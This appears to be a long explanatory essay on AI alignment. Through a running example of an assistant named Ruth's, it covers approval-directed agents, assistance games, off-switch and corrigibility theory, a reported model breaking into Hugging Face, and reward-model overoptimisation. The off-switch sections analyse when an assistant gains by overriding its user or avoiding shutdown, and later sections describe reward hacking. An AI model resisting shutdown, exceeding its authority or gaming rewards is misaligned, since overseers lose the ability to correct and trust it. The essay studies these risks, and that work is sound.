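In 2014, Christiano proposed a way to build such a system, which he called an approval-directed agent. The agent estimates how highly its user would rate each possible action if she thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. An assistant with the goal of lowering Ruth's blood pressure might hide her salt or cancel her dinner with friends. An approval-directed assistant would hide the salt only if it predicted that she would approve.

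Ruth's ratings of actions have to reflect the stakes. Suppose her nephew becomes seriously ill if he eats dairy, and the assistant is 99% sure that a ready-made curry contains none. It could also serve plain rice and beans, which are certainly safe. If Ruth would rate the best available dinner 1 and anything else 0, the curry has an expected rating of 0.99 and the beans 0.01, so the assistant serves the curry. If she would instead rate a safe curry 1, the beans 0.995 and a curry that makes her nephew ill 0, the curry's expected rating is still 0.99 but the beans' is 0.995, so the assistant serves the beans.

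The main drawback of this approach is that the assistant can't make good use of ideas Ruth wouldn't understand. If she were rating chess moves, a brilliant sacrifice might look to her like a blunder. Christiano accepts that the quality of the decisions is limited by whichever is weaker, the user or the agent. He hoped to raise that limit gradually by having other AI systems help the user, as in amplification.

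In return, he expected mistakes to be milder. If Ruth rates proposals carelessly because she is tired, the assistant will plan careless dinners, and she will probably notice. By contrast, an assistant with a slightly wrong goal might have a reason to hide the error from her. Critics replied that a search through enough possible actions will find one whose description misleads or manipulates the person rating it. *In defense of maximization*, an essay on Arbital, answers that the user can ask comparably powerful systems to find misunderstandings and raise the strongest objections, or listen to two of them argue for different actions. This is a reasonable answer for factual tricks, but it relies on something close to debate, which researchers have hardly tested on questions of value.

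A newer training method called MONA applies a similar idea one step at a time. The researcher David Lindner told AXRP (2025) that the system gets one reward for the immediate result of each action and another for how much sense people think the action makes in the long term. The first reward is zero for most intermediate steps, so most of the reward for these steps comes from people's judgment of the plan.

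### Assistance games

An assistant can also treat Ruth's behaviour as evidence of a goal that the two of them share. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game played by a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on values that only the human knows. Researchers now usually call such games assistance games.

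Assistance games correct two flaws in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that watches Ruth make coffee every morning and adopts her reward function might end up trying to get coffee for itself, whereas in an assistance game it tries to get coffee for Ruth. Ordinary methods also assume that Ruth acts as if nobody were watching, but if she wants the robot to make her coffee, she would do better to explain the coffee machine and show the robot where she keeps the spare beans.

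Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to show why a person can benefit from teaching a robot her preferences. She first makes two items, choosing between paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that she prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot can conclude that she has no strong preference and make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

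For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games, with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In their game, a person builds a house in the video game Minecraft from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The assistant has to work out the design from what she does and help her build it.

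A standard reinforcement learning method barely helped. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. In AssistanceZero, one part of the neural network predicts the blueprint and another predicts the person's next action. The system uses both predictions to plan ahead.

The researchers also needed simulated people to train the assistant with. Simulations that pursued the goal almost perfectly finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. A simulation that combined planning with imitation matched real people much more closely, although the researchers had recorded only five people. With this simulated partner, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and reduced the partner's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper reduced them only to 241.

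Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how it responded to correction: when a participant removed one or two wrongly placed blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the other wrong ones itself. Intent alignment calls for this behaviour, but the participants had a complete blueprint in which every block was either right or wrong, and Ruth has no blueprint for her week. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way, with simulated users whose tasks take several messages to explain, so that a model does better by asking questions, but they have not yet tested this.

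### The off switch

Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction, which includes letting people change it or shut it down. A system with almost any goal has some reason to prevent shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks when an assistant that is unsure of its user's values would leave its off switch enabled.

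Suppose Ruth's assistant could sign her up for a year of meal deliveries. It thinks this would be worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If it signs her up without asking, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Switching itself off is worth 0. It can also propose the plan and wait, so that Ruth can either allow it or switch the assistant off. If she always judges correctly, she allows the plan only when it is good, which gives 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, she stops some good plans and allows some bad ones, and the expected value is

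0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−20) = 3.2

Waiting is still the best choice. The assistant benefits from the off switch because Ruth's decision gives it information about what she values. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting could never beat the better of the other two choices.

The answer changes if the assistant is 95% confident that the plan is good.

| What the assistant does | Expected value at 60% confidence | Expected value at 95% confidence |
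|---|---|---|
| Signs her up without asking | −2 | 8.5 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Lets Ruth decide, if she never errs | 6 | 9.5 |
| Lets Ruth decide, if she errs 20% of the time | 3.2 | 7.4 |

With a user who errs this often, the assistant gains by overriding her whenever its confidence is above about 89%. Below 33%, it drops the plan without mentioning it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational person, but an assistant certain of her values will wait only if she is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that an assistant whose user is not fully rational will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

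Overriding isn't always wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. If the assistant's 95% estimate is accurate, Ruth will on average be better off without the choice. But if the real probability is 60%, overriding her gives −2 instead of 3.2. People most need a working off switch when their assistant is confidently wrong, but that confidence removes its incentive to leave the switch working.

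Designers could make the assistant less confident than its evidence justifies, but then it would ask too often or do too little. At 95% confidence, asking Ruth raises the expected value only from 8.5 to 9.5, even if her answers are perfectly reliable, so the assistant shouldn't ask if the interruption reduces the value for her by more than 1. The loss from underconfidence grows when the assistant has many actions to choose from.

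The assistant also tends to grow more confident as it learns. If it defers to Ruth because she knows more about her values than it does, it can study her until that is no longer true, and then it has no further reason to defer. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates a worse version with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but isn't quite sure which colour that is. The AI is uncertain about the colour and not about whether to make paperclips, so no answer about colours would make it stop.

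### When the assistant knows things the user doesn't

Even a perfectly rational user may not know everything the assistant knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) showed that in this case the best joint plan can include the assistant acting without permission. In the paper's example, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely.

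| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she does best by allowing the code on version 2.0 and refusing it on version 1.0, for an average of 1. She and the assistant do better if it runs the older code at once and waits only with the newer code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

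The assistant could tell Ruth which code it has, but sending her more messages may not make it more willing to wait for her. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision. But adding limited communication can make the assistant defer less often, and so can giving the user more information.

### Carey's objection

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that these results require the assistant's model of its own uncertainty to be correct. People want an off switch mainly for when something has gone wrong in the system, and the error may well be in that model.

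In his example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the user, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. Only the user knows which value the risky action has. But in 10% of systems, a programmer has put a plus sign instead of a minus, so the system thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. A faulty system still knows it is uncertain and treats the user's instructions as evidence, but the evidence can't help because the risky action looks better than the safe one either way.

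The faulty system therefore takes the risky action even when the user tells it to stop. In 5% of cases she loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9, so she would be better off without the system. If the programmers had hard-coded it to obey the off switch, she could order the safe action and shut the system down if it disobeyed. Her average would then be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

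A hard-coded off switch stops working if the system can avoid situations where the user is able to press it. Programmers could offer a large reward for shutting down, but then a system that was working properly would shut itself down too. They could instead offer a reward equal to what the system expected to get by continuing to run. In Carey's example, the system then leaves the switch alone if avoiding it would slightly reduce its reward, and avoids it if doing so would slightly increase its reward, such as by letting it reuse the switch's parts.

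One reply, from Milli and colleagues (2017), is to have the system obey every instruction for a while and test whether its model predicts what the user asks for. If the model predicts badly, the system keeps obeying permanently. Carey answers that a system may be unable to detect its own mistake. If it confuses shutting down with some other action, it may predict the user's instructions perfectly and still do the wrong thing.

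*Abstract approval-direction* argues that an approval-directed system, which chooses actions its user would rate highly, will almost as a direct result follow instructions even when it thinks it has a better idea. When Ruth says "stop", the assistant only has to predict that she wants it to stop, without working out whether stopping is good for her. This prediction is much easier and so safer to rely on, though a sign error in the predicted ratings would be as bad as one in the reward.

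Carey himself suggested a small shutdown module that programmers can check thoroughly and that works even if the rest of the system is full of errors. The system must also have no reason to damage or avoid the module. He thought it feasible to describe such a system as an assistance game. *Human Control* (2023), his later paper with Tom Everitt, gives conditions under which an assistance game does lead to proper shutdown. These include that the assistant knows what the person has observed, and that the person never asks for shutdown when it isn't needed, though real users sometimes will.

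### Knowing what people value and acting on it

Language models can often tell what Ruth means by "something quick, no dairy", but researchers disagree about how much this helps. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argues that GPT-4 makes one part of alignment easier than MIRI's researchers had suggested. They had warned that human values are too complex to write down, so a machine might carry out a wish literally, like a genie that gets your mother out of a burning building by throwing her from a window. GPT-4 usually does what people intend, and it judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does. Developers could therefore use a model like it to evaluate outcomes, which would give them something close to the value function they lacked. Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

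Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI replied that he had never expected a superintelligent system to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He thinks the hard part is getting human values into a system's preferences, and that the complexity of those values matters because it makes this harder. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, since the machine would need bearings but they were never the main obstacle to building it.

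Other readers argued about whether being able to ask a model is worth much. One pointed out that a program could also phone a stranger and ask what is good, and that this would not be a breakthrough. Another answered that a stranger would be slow and know nothing about the decision, whereas a language model inside the system could use all the information the system has. A third thought that a better model of the world makes every goal easier to specify, not just human values, so training may be no more likely to instil the right one.

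*What Values May an AI Learn?* explains how training could favour the wrong value. Suppose developers reward a chatbot whenever people like its answers. Honesty earns rewards most of the time. Telling people what they already believe is about as easy to learn and earns slightly more, because people sometimes mark a true answer as wrong. Similarly, "do what the user wants" earns slightly less than "write what the user will like". The essay analyses a simplified system that learns its values from scratch. It acknowledges that today's language models start from human writing, which probably helps explain why they are mostly nice.

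Barnett seems right that the ability to judge outcomes is useful, and an intent-aligned assistant plainly needs it. But a system can recognise the limits of a task and still ignore them. One commenter asked how anybody could tell that GPT-4 merely predicts preferences and has none of its own. Nobody in the exchange had a test to settle this, so models' behaviour when they have the chance to exceed their instructions is better evidence than their statements about values.

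### Models that exceed their authority

*Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face*, a post from August 2026, proposes ways to study an OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One incident can't show how often models exceed their authority. The model may have been pursuing a high score in a way its developers didn't intend, but the break-in alone doesn't establish that.

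Developers could look for such behaviour in a simulation. For example, they could ask a model to test the security of one company's computers, but leave it a way to reach a second company's computers by tampering with software that both companies use. They could then count the runs in which the model attacks the second company without being asked to. If they switch off the product's safeguards for the test, the count won't show how often the released product would do this.

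Such a test would reveal little about how often an assistant would overstep while buying groceries. It also wouldn't show why the model overstepped. The model may have misunderstood its limits, which is compatible with being aligned on Christiano's definition, or it may have understood them and exceeded them anyway. Researchers could separate the two by asking the model, in a fresh session, whether each action was within its authority. If it correctly answers that an action it took in the test was not, ignorance is a less likely explanation, and clearer instructions alone are unlikely to fix the problem.

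### Whose intent, and what if it harms others

Christiano's written definition concerns a system and its operator. In the podcast interview he speaks more loosely of a system that does "what we want", and his bad example is a system that works against humanity. For most products, "the operator" and "we" refer to different people. Ruth uses the assistant, but a company built it, and a supermarket may pay the company to have its own brands recommended. If the supermarket's pasta sauce is saltier than the one Ruth usually buys, the assistant can't follow everybody's intent, and the definition doesn't specify whose it should follow.

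Assistance games have the same gap, because the basic version has one human with one reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a robot that serves several people with competing aims as an interesting extension, but that robot would need a rule for combining the people's rewards, which is the problem that aiming at intent was meant to postpone.

A user can also want something that harms people who aren't using the system. Suppose the company that hopes to build the dam asks its assistant for 500 letters of support from invented residents. The request is clear, so an assistant that asks questions only when it is unsure won't ask any. The company got what it wanted, so it won't correct the assistant afterwards, and the families in the valley can't switch the assistant off.

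## How much error an estimate can carry before a system acts on it

An assistant that aims only to do what Ruth intends still has to estimate what she wants before it acts. A small error in the estimate may do no harm when the assistant compares two dinners, but it can do a lot of harm when the assistant searches thousands for the one with the highest score, because the search also finds the dinners that the estimate overrates most.

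Regret is the value lost by acting on an estimate instead of on the truth. If the best available dinner is worth 8 to Ruth and the assistant serves one worth 6, the regret is 2, no matter how high the assistant scored the dinner it served.

### The best-looking option

Suppose the true values of the dinners follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The assistant's errors follow the same distribution and are independent of the true values. Each dinner's score is its true value plus the assistant's error. Across all the dinners, the errors average out to zero. But the dinner with the highest score usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the assistant overrated it.

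| Dinners searched | Score of the best-looking dinner | Its true value | True value of the best dinner | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 | 1.13 |

Averaged over many searches, the highest-scoring of 100 dinners has a score of about 3.5 and a value of about 1.8, while the highest-scoring of 10,000 has a score of about 5.4 and a value of about 2.7. Searching longer finds better dinners, but the gap between score and value grows from about 1.8 to about 2.7.

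Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for this case. The share of a high score that reflects true value is, on average,

variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

which is one half here. An assistant that knew this could halve all its scores. It would still pick the same dinner from the list, but it would make better decisions about whether to try something new. If Ruth's usual pizza is certainly worth 2, the best-looking of 100 new dinners seems better at 3.5 but is worse on average.

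Errors usually vary in size, so a single correction for all the scores isn't enough. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for dinners Ruth often eats and 3 for dishes she has never tried. By the same rule, a familiar dinner that scores 4 is worth 3.2 on average, and an unfamiliar one with the same score is worth 0.4. A search for the highest score will mostly pick unfamiliar dishes, which the assistant knows least about.

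### When a few errors are enormous

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution but less rare under a heavy-tailed one, because the probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the error grows. Financial returns are a common example of a heavy-tailed distribution.

Suppose one dinner in 1,000 has a fault in its data, such as a misplaced decimal point, that adds a huge random amount to its score. If the assistant searches 100 dinners, usually none of them has a fault, and its choice is worth 1.6 on average. If it searches 1,000, the average falls to 0.84. If it searches 10,000, it almost certainly picks the dinner whose fault adds the most to its score, and that dinner is worth no more on average than one chosen at random.

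In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this result. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the errors are independent of the true values and have much heavier tails, options with extremely high scores are no better on average than any others. If the independent errors have light enough tails instead, selecting more strongly for high scores keeps finding better options, as long as the true values have no upper limit.

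Whether an estimate's errors are independent of the true value matters as well as how heavy their tails are. Kwa and colleagues describe an estimate that is exactly right about very good and very bad options but noisy about those within one standard deviation of the average. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. Even so, a long search will nearly always pick a middling option, because noise produces extremely high scores far more often than high true value does.

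They also examined two open-source reward models, with up to 30,000 pieces of text per test. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too, although one test was ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring text found no scores large enough to cause the catastrophic version of the problem, but it covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it couldn't rule such scores out.

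### Low average error and high regret

Developers can measure a reward model's average error on answers like those it learned from. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that a low average error doesn't guarantee low regret in best-of-N sampling. In this method, a language model writes N answers and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest.

Suppose a reward model scores answers from 0 to 1 and is exactly right except on one answer in 10,000, which is worthless and should score 0 but scores 1. The model's mean squared error is only 0.0001. If a system picks the highest-scoring of 10 answers, there is about a 0.1% chance that they include a misscored one. If it picks from 10,000, the chance is 63%, and the system will return a misscored answer unless another answer also scores 1.

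Huang and colleagues prove that in bad cases the regret grows roughly as √(Nε²), where ε² is the mean squared error. With N = 10,000 and ε² = 0.0001, this comes to 1, the whole width of the scale.

A guarantee is possible if the language model already gives good answers reasonably often, a condition called coverage. The average error mostly reflects common answers, so it is a poor measure of the error on very rare ones. With an average error of 0.0001, no method can guarantee a regret below 0.01 if the good answer comes up once in 16 attempts, or below 0.1 if it comes up once in 1,600.

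The system must also choose N well, because a small search may miss the good answers and a large one finds answers that the estimate rates too highly. Even with the best N, the regret of best-of-N sampling may shrink only in proportion to ε^(2/3), while a better method can make it shrink in proportion to ε. If ε is 0.001, these rates give 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. Best-of-N matches the better method under a stricter form of coverage, in which the language model rarely misses any of the good answers.

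### Measurements of overoptimisation

Overoptimisation happens when a system's score on an estimate keeps rising while the true value of its results falls. Gao and colleagues measured it at OpenAI in 2022. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these. They then optimised language models against the smaller models' scores and treated the large model's score as the true value.

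The true score first rose and then fell. For best-of-N sampling, it followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model and d measures how far the system has moved from its original behaviour. More exactly, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

where Q(x) is the original probability of answer x and P(x) is the new one. The KL divergence is 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers and 10.0 for the best of 60,000. According to the formula, the true score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared. The researchers chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also predicted the results up to 60,000.

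If the errors were independent normal noise, as in the dinner example, the true score would never fall. Gao and colleagues think it fell mainly because the search moved to answers unlike those in the training data. For instance, if longer answers were better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance.

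Researchers have since found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it in methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, where correcting for answer length did not remove it. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes it as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

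The 2022 study didn't establish how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. Whichever is smaller, ln M or K, holds back the gain. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a model with 70 billion parameters, and the formula fitted the peak scores closely. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, but both imply that more data helps slowly. If the gain is proportional to √ln M, 500 times as many comparisons raise it by only about 40%.

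Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. For best-of-N sampling, twice as many relevant comparisons would justify searching roughly twice as many answers. They haven't yet tested the rule with human preferences. Both their study and Gao's used a model in place of people, so neither measured how far people's judgments differ from what they value.

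### Searching less and staying close

The simplest remedy is to search less. In the first dinner example, where the errors are well behaved, choosing from 100 dinners instead of 10,000 loses 0.95 of true value. With the faulty data, the smaller search does much better. The assistant may not be able to detect which case applies, and Huang and colleagues point out that the safe limit can differ from one question to the next.

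The case for limits is stronger for very capable systems. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which a capable enough system that maximises a fixed, imperfect measure of outcomes will cause a catastrophe, unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe. For example, a program that made random changes to an electricity grid's code would be unlikely to get even one accepted, whereas a very capable program could change how the whole grid runs.

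Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. The argument assumes that almost every outcome such a system could bring about is nearly worthless compared with the present, and that nobody corrects its objective. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known examples of reward hacking have been harmless and that developers can usually fix the objective. This is a good reply to the argument when people can catch a mistake early and reverse it, but a much weaker one when the first serious mistake is permanent.

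Developers can also subtract from the score a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model. This keeps the system near behaviour that the reward model has seen, where its estimates are most reliable, but it also discourages good behaviour that the system seldom showed before. In Gao's experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early and didn't raise the true score at a given KL divergence.

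Heavy-tailed errors can make the KL penalty ineffective. Suppose a language model gives one worthless answer once in a million attempts, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 10,000. Training the model to give that answer once in a thousand attempts raises the average score by about 10. The KL divergence from the original model is then only 0.006, about a thirtieth of the divergence produced by always picking the better of two answers. Capping the scores would prevent this, but Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can cause other errors. For example, capped rewards would give a share-trading system no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

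Huang and colleagues propose a more cautious way to choose among many answers. Their algorithm discards every answer that scores below a cut-off, then picks among the rest with probability proportional to how far each score is above the cut-off. An answer 0.4 above is twice as likely to be chosen as one 0.2 above, whereas best-of-N would always pick the higher-scoring one. A single overrated answer among thousands then has little influence. Huang and colleagues prove that the regret stays below a fixed bound however many answers the system considers. On school mathematics problems, best-of-N became less accurate as N grew, while the new method's accuracy held steady. Developers still have to decide how cautious to make the algorithm, and the ideal setting depends on the size of the errors, which they may not know.

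### Using several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same options. Suppose three models score two dinners for Ruth, giving a mushroom curry 9, 8 and 1, and a lentil soup 6, 6 and 5. The curry has the higher average, 6.0 against 5.7. Worst-case optimisation compares each option's lowest score, so it picks the soup, whose lowest score is 5, over the curry, whose lowest is 1. This protects Ruth if the 1 reflects a real problem that the other two models missed. If the 1 is a mistake, she misses out on a good curry. In a large ensemble, at least one model will give a low score to almost any new option.

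*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested averaging reward models' scores and worst-case optimisation, which uses the lowest score, over four rounds of training. With small reward models, averaging was not clearly better than using only the latest model. Both methods worked better with larger reward models, and by the fourth round they came close to the best method in the study. But neither can correct a mistake that all the models share. If every model learned from the same comparisons to reward apologies, even the lowest score for an apologetic answer will be too high.

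### Asking again where the system now operates

The best method in Wolf's study was to collect new comparisons of the system's latest answers in each round and train a new reward model on all the comparisons so far. This addresses the cause of the problem by training the reward model on the answers that optimisation has started to produce. Strong optimisation pushed the true score below zero after one round, but after four rounds the score stayed positive at similar distances from the starting behaviour.

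The gains flattened after about three rounds, though, and some overoptimisation remained. Restarting each round from the original language model worked most reliably. A system that instead kept training from its latest version overoptimised in the second round and never recovered. Wolf and colleagues used small language models and an automated judge, so the number of useful rounds may differ for larger systems with human judges.

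New judgments also take people's time, and they help only if people can see what went wrong. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. People making further comparisons from the same camera angle would have rewarded the same trick. Similarly, if the assistant has the wrong error model for Ruth's choices, more choices of the same kind won't correct it.

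### Judging whether an estimate is fit to use

A high score from the reward model is therefore not enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the finished system against human judgments kept out of training, prompts designed to expose failures, safety tests and checks on whether its confidence matches its accuracy. For an estimate of people's values, developers can work through six questions:

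1. Who answered the questions? They should include the people the decision affects, and developers should keep a record of who is missing.
2. Are the answers stable? People should answer some questions again on another day and in other words.
3. Does the estimate predict answers it hasn't seen? Developers should compare its accuracy with how often people agree with themselves, and with a simple guess such as the most common answer.
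4. Is it accurate about the options the system would select? People should judge a sample of the system's top choices and a random sample of the other options. If the estimate is right about the random sample but overrates the top choices, the search is exploiting its errors.
5. What would an error cost? If acting gains G when the estimate is right and loses L when it is wrong, the system should act only if the probability of being right is above L/(G + L). That is 50% when the two are equal and 99% when the loss is 99 times the gain.
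6. Can people notice the error and undo it? If they can, L is smaller and the mistake provides new information. If not, a person should decide.

The probability in the fifth question has to come from the answer to the fourth, because accuracy on ordinary options can be much higher than accuracy on the ones a search selects. Small samples also can't rule out rare disasters. If 20 selected options all turn out well, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 successes in a row.

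### Weeknight dinners and donor hearts

Ruth's weeknight dinners pass easily. She answered the questions herself, and if she answered a few of them twice, the assistant knows roughly how consistent she is. It can test its top choices by serving some and asking what she thought. A disappointing curry spoils only one evening, she will notice it at once, and she can have pizza the next day. The assistant can therefore start with a fairly rough estimate, try one unfamiliar dish a week and learn from her reaction. But because her nephew is allergic to dairy, the assistant should exclude it when he visits, however well a dish scores, and check the labels or ask.

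The policy for allocating donor hearts is much harder to approve. It does badly on the first two questions because the 26 people whose answers set its weights don't represent patients or the public, and the stability of those answers is unknown. To answer the fourth question, researchers would need to show patients, doctors and members of the public unlabelled simulated results from the chosen policy and its rivals side by side, and ask which they prefer.

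How much an error in the estimated weights matters depends on which policies are being compared. In the simulation, the optimised policy did better than current US policy on every outcome except the distance hearts travel, so only someone who put great weight on distance would prefer the current policy. Even large errors in the weights would hardly affect that comparison. They matter much more in the choice between the optimised policy and the rule that puts life years first, because that choice depends on the weight given to a little extra life per heart relative to more transplants for disadvantaged groups.

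Officials can repeal a policy, but they can't take back a transplanted heart or revive a patient who died waiting. The simulation could also be wrong, and its six outcomes don't cover everything people care about. The estimate is good enough to show that current policy deserves a review and to propose two alternatives, but not for a system to choose between them, or to start allocating hearts without approval from people accountable for the result.
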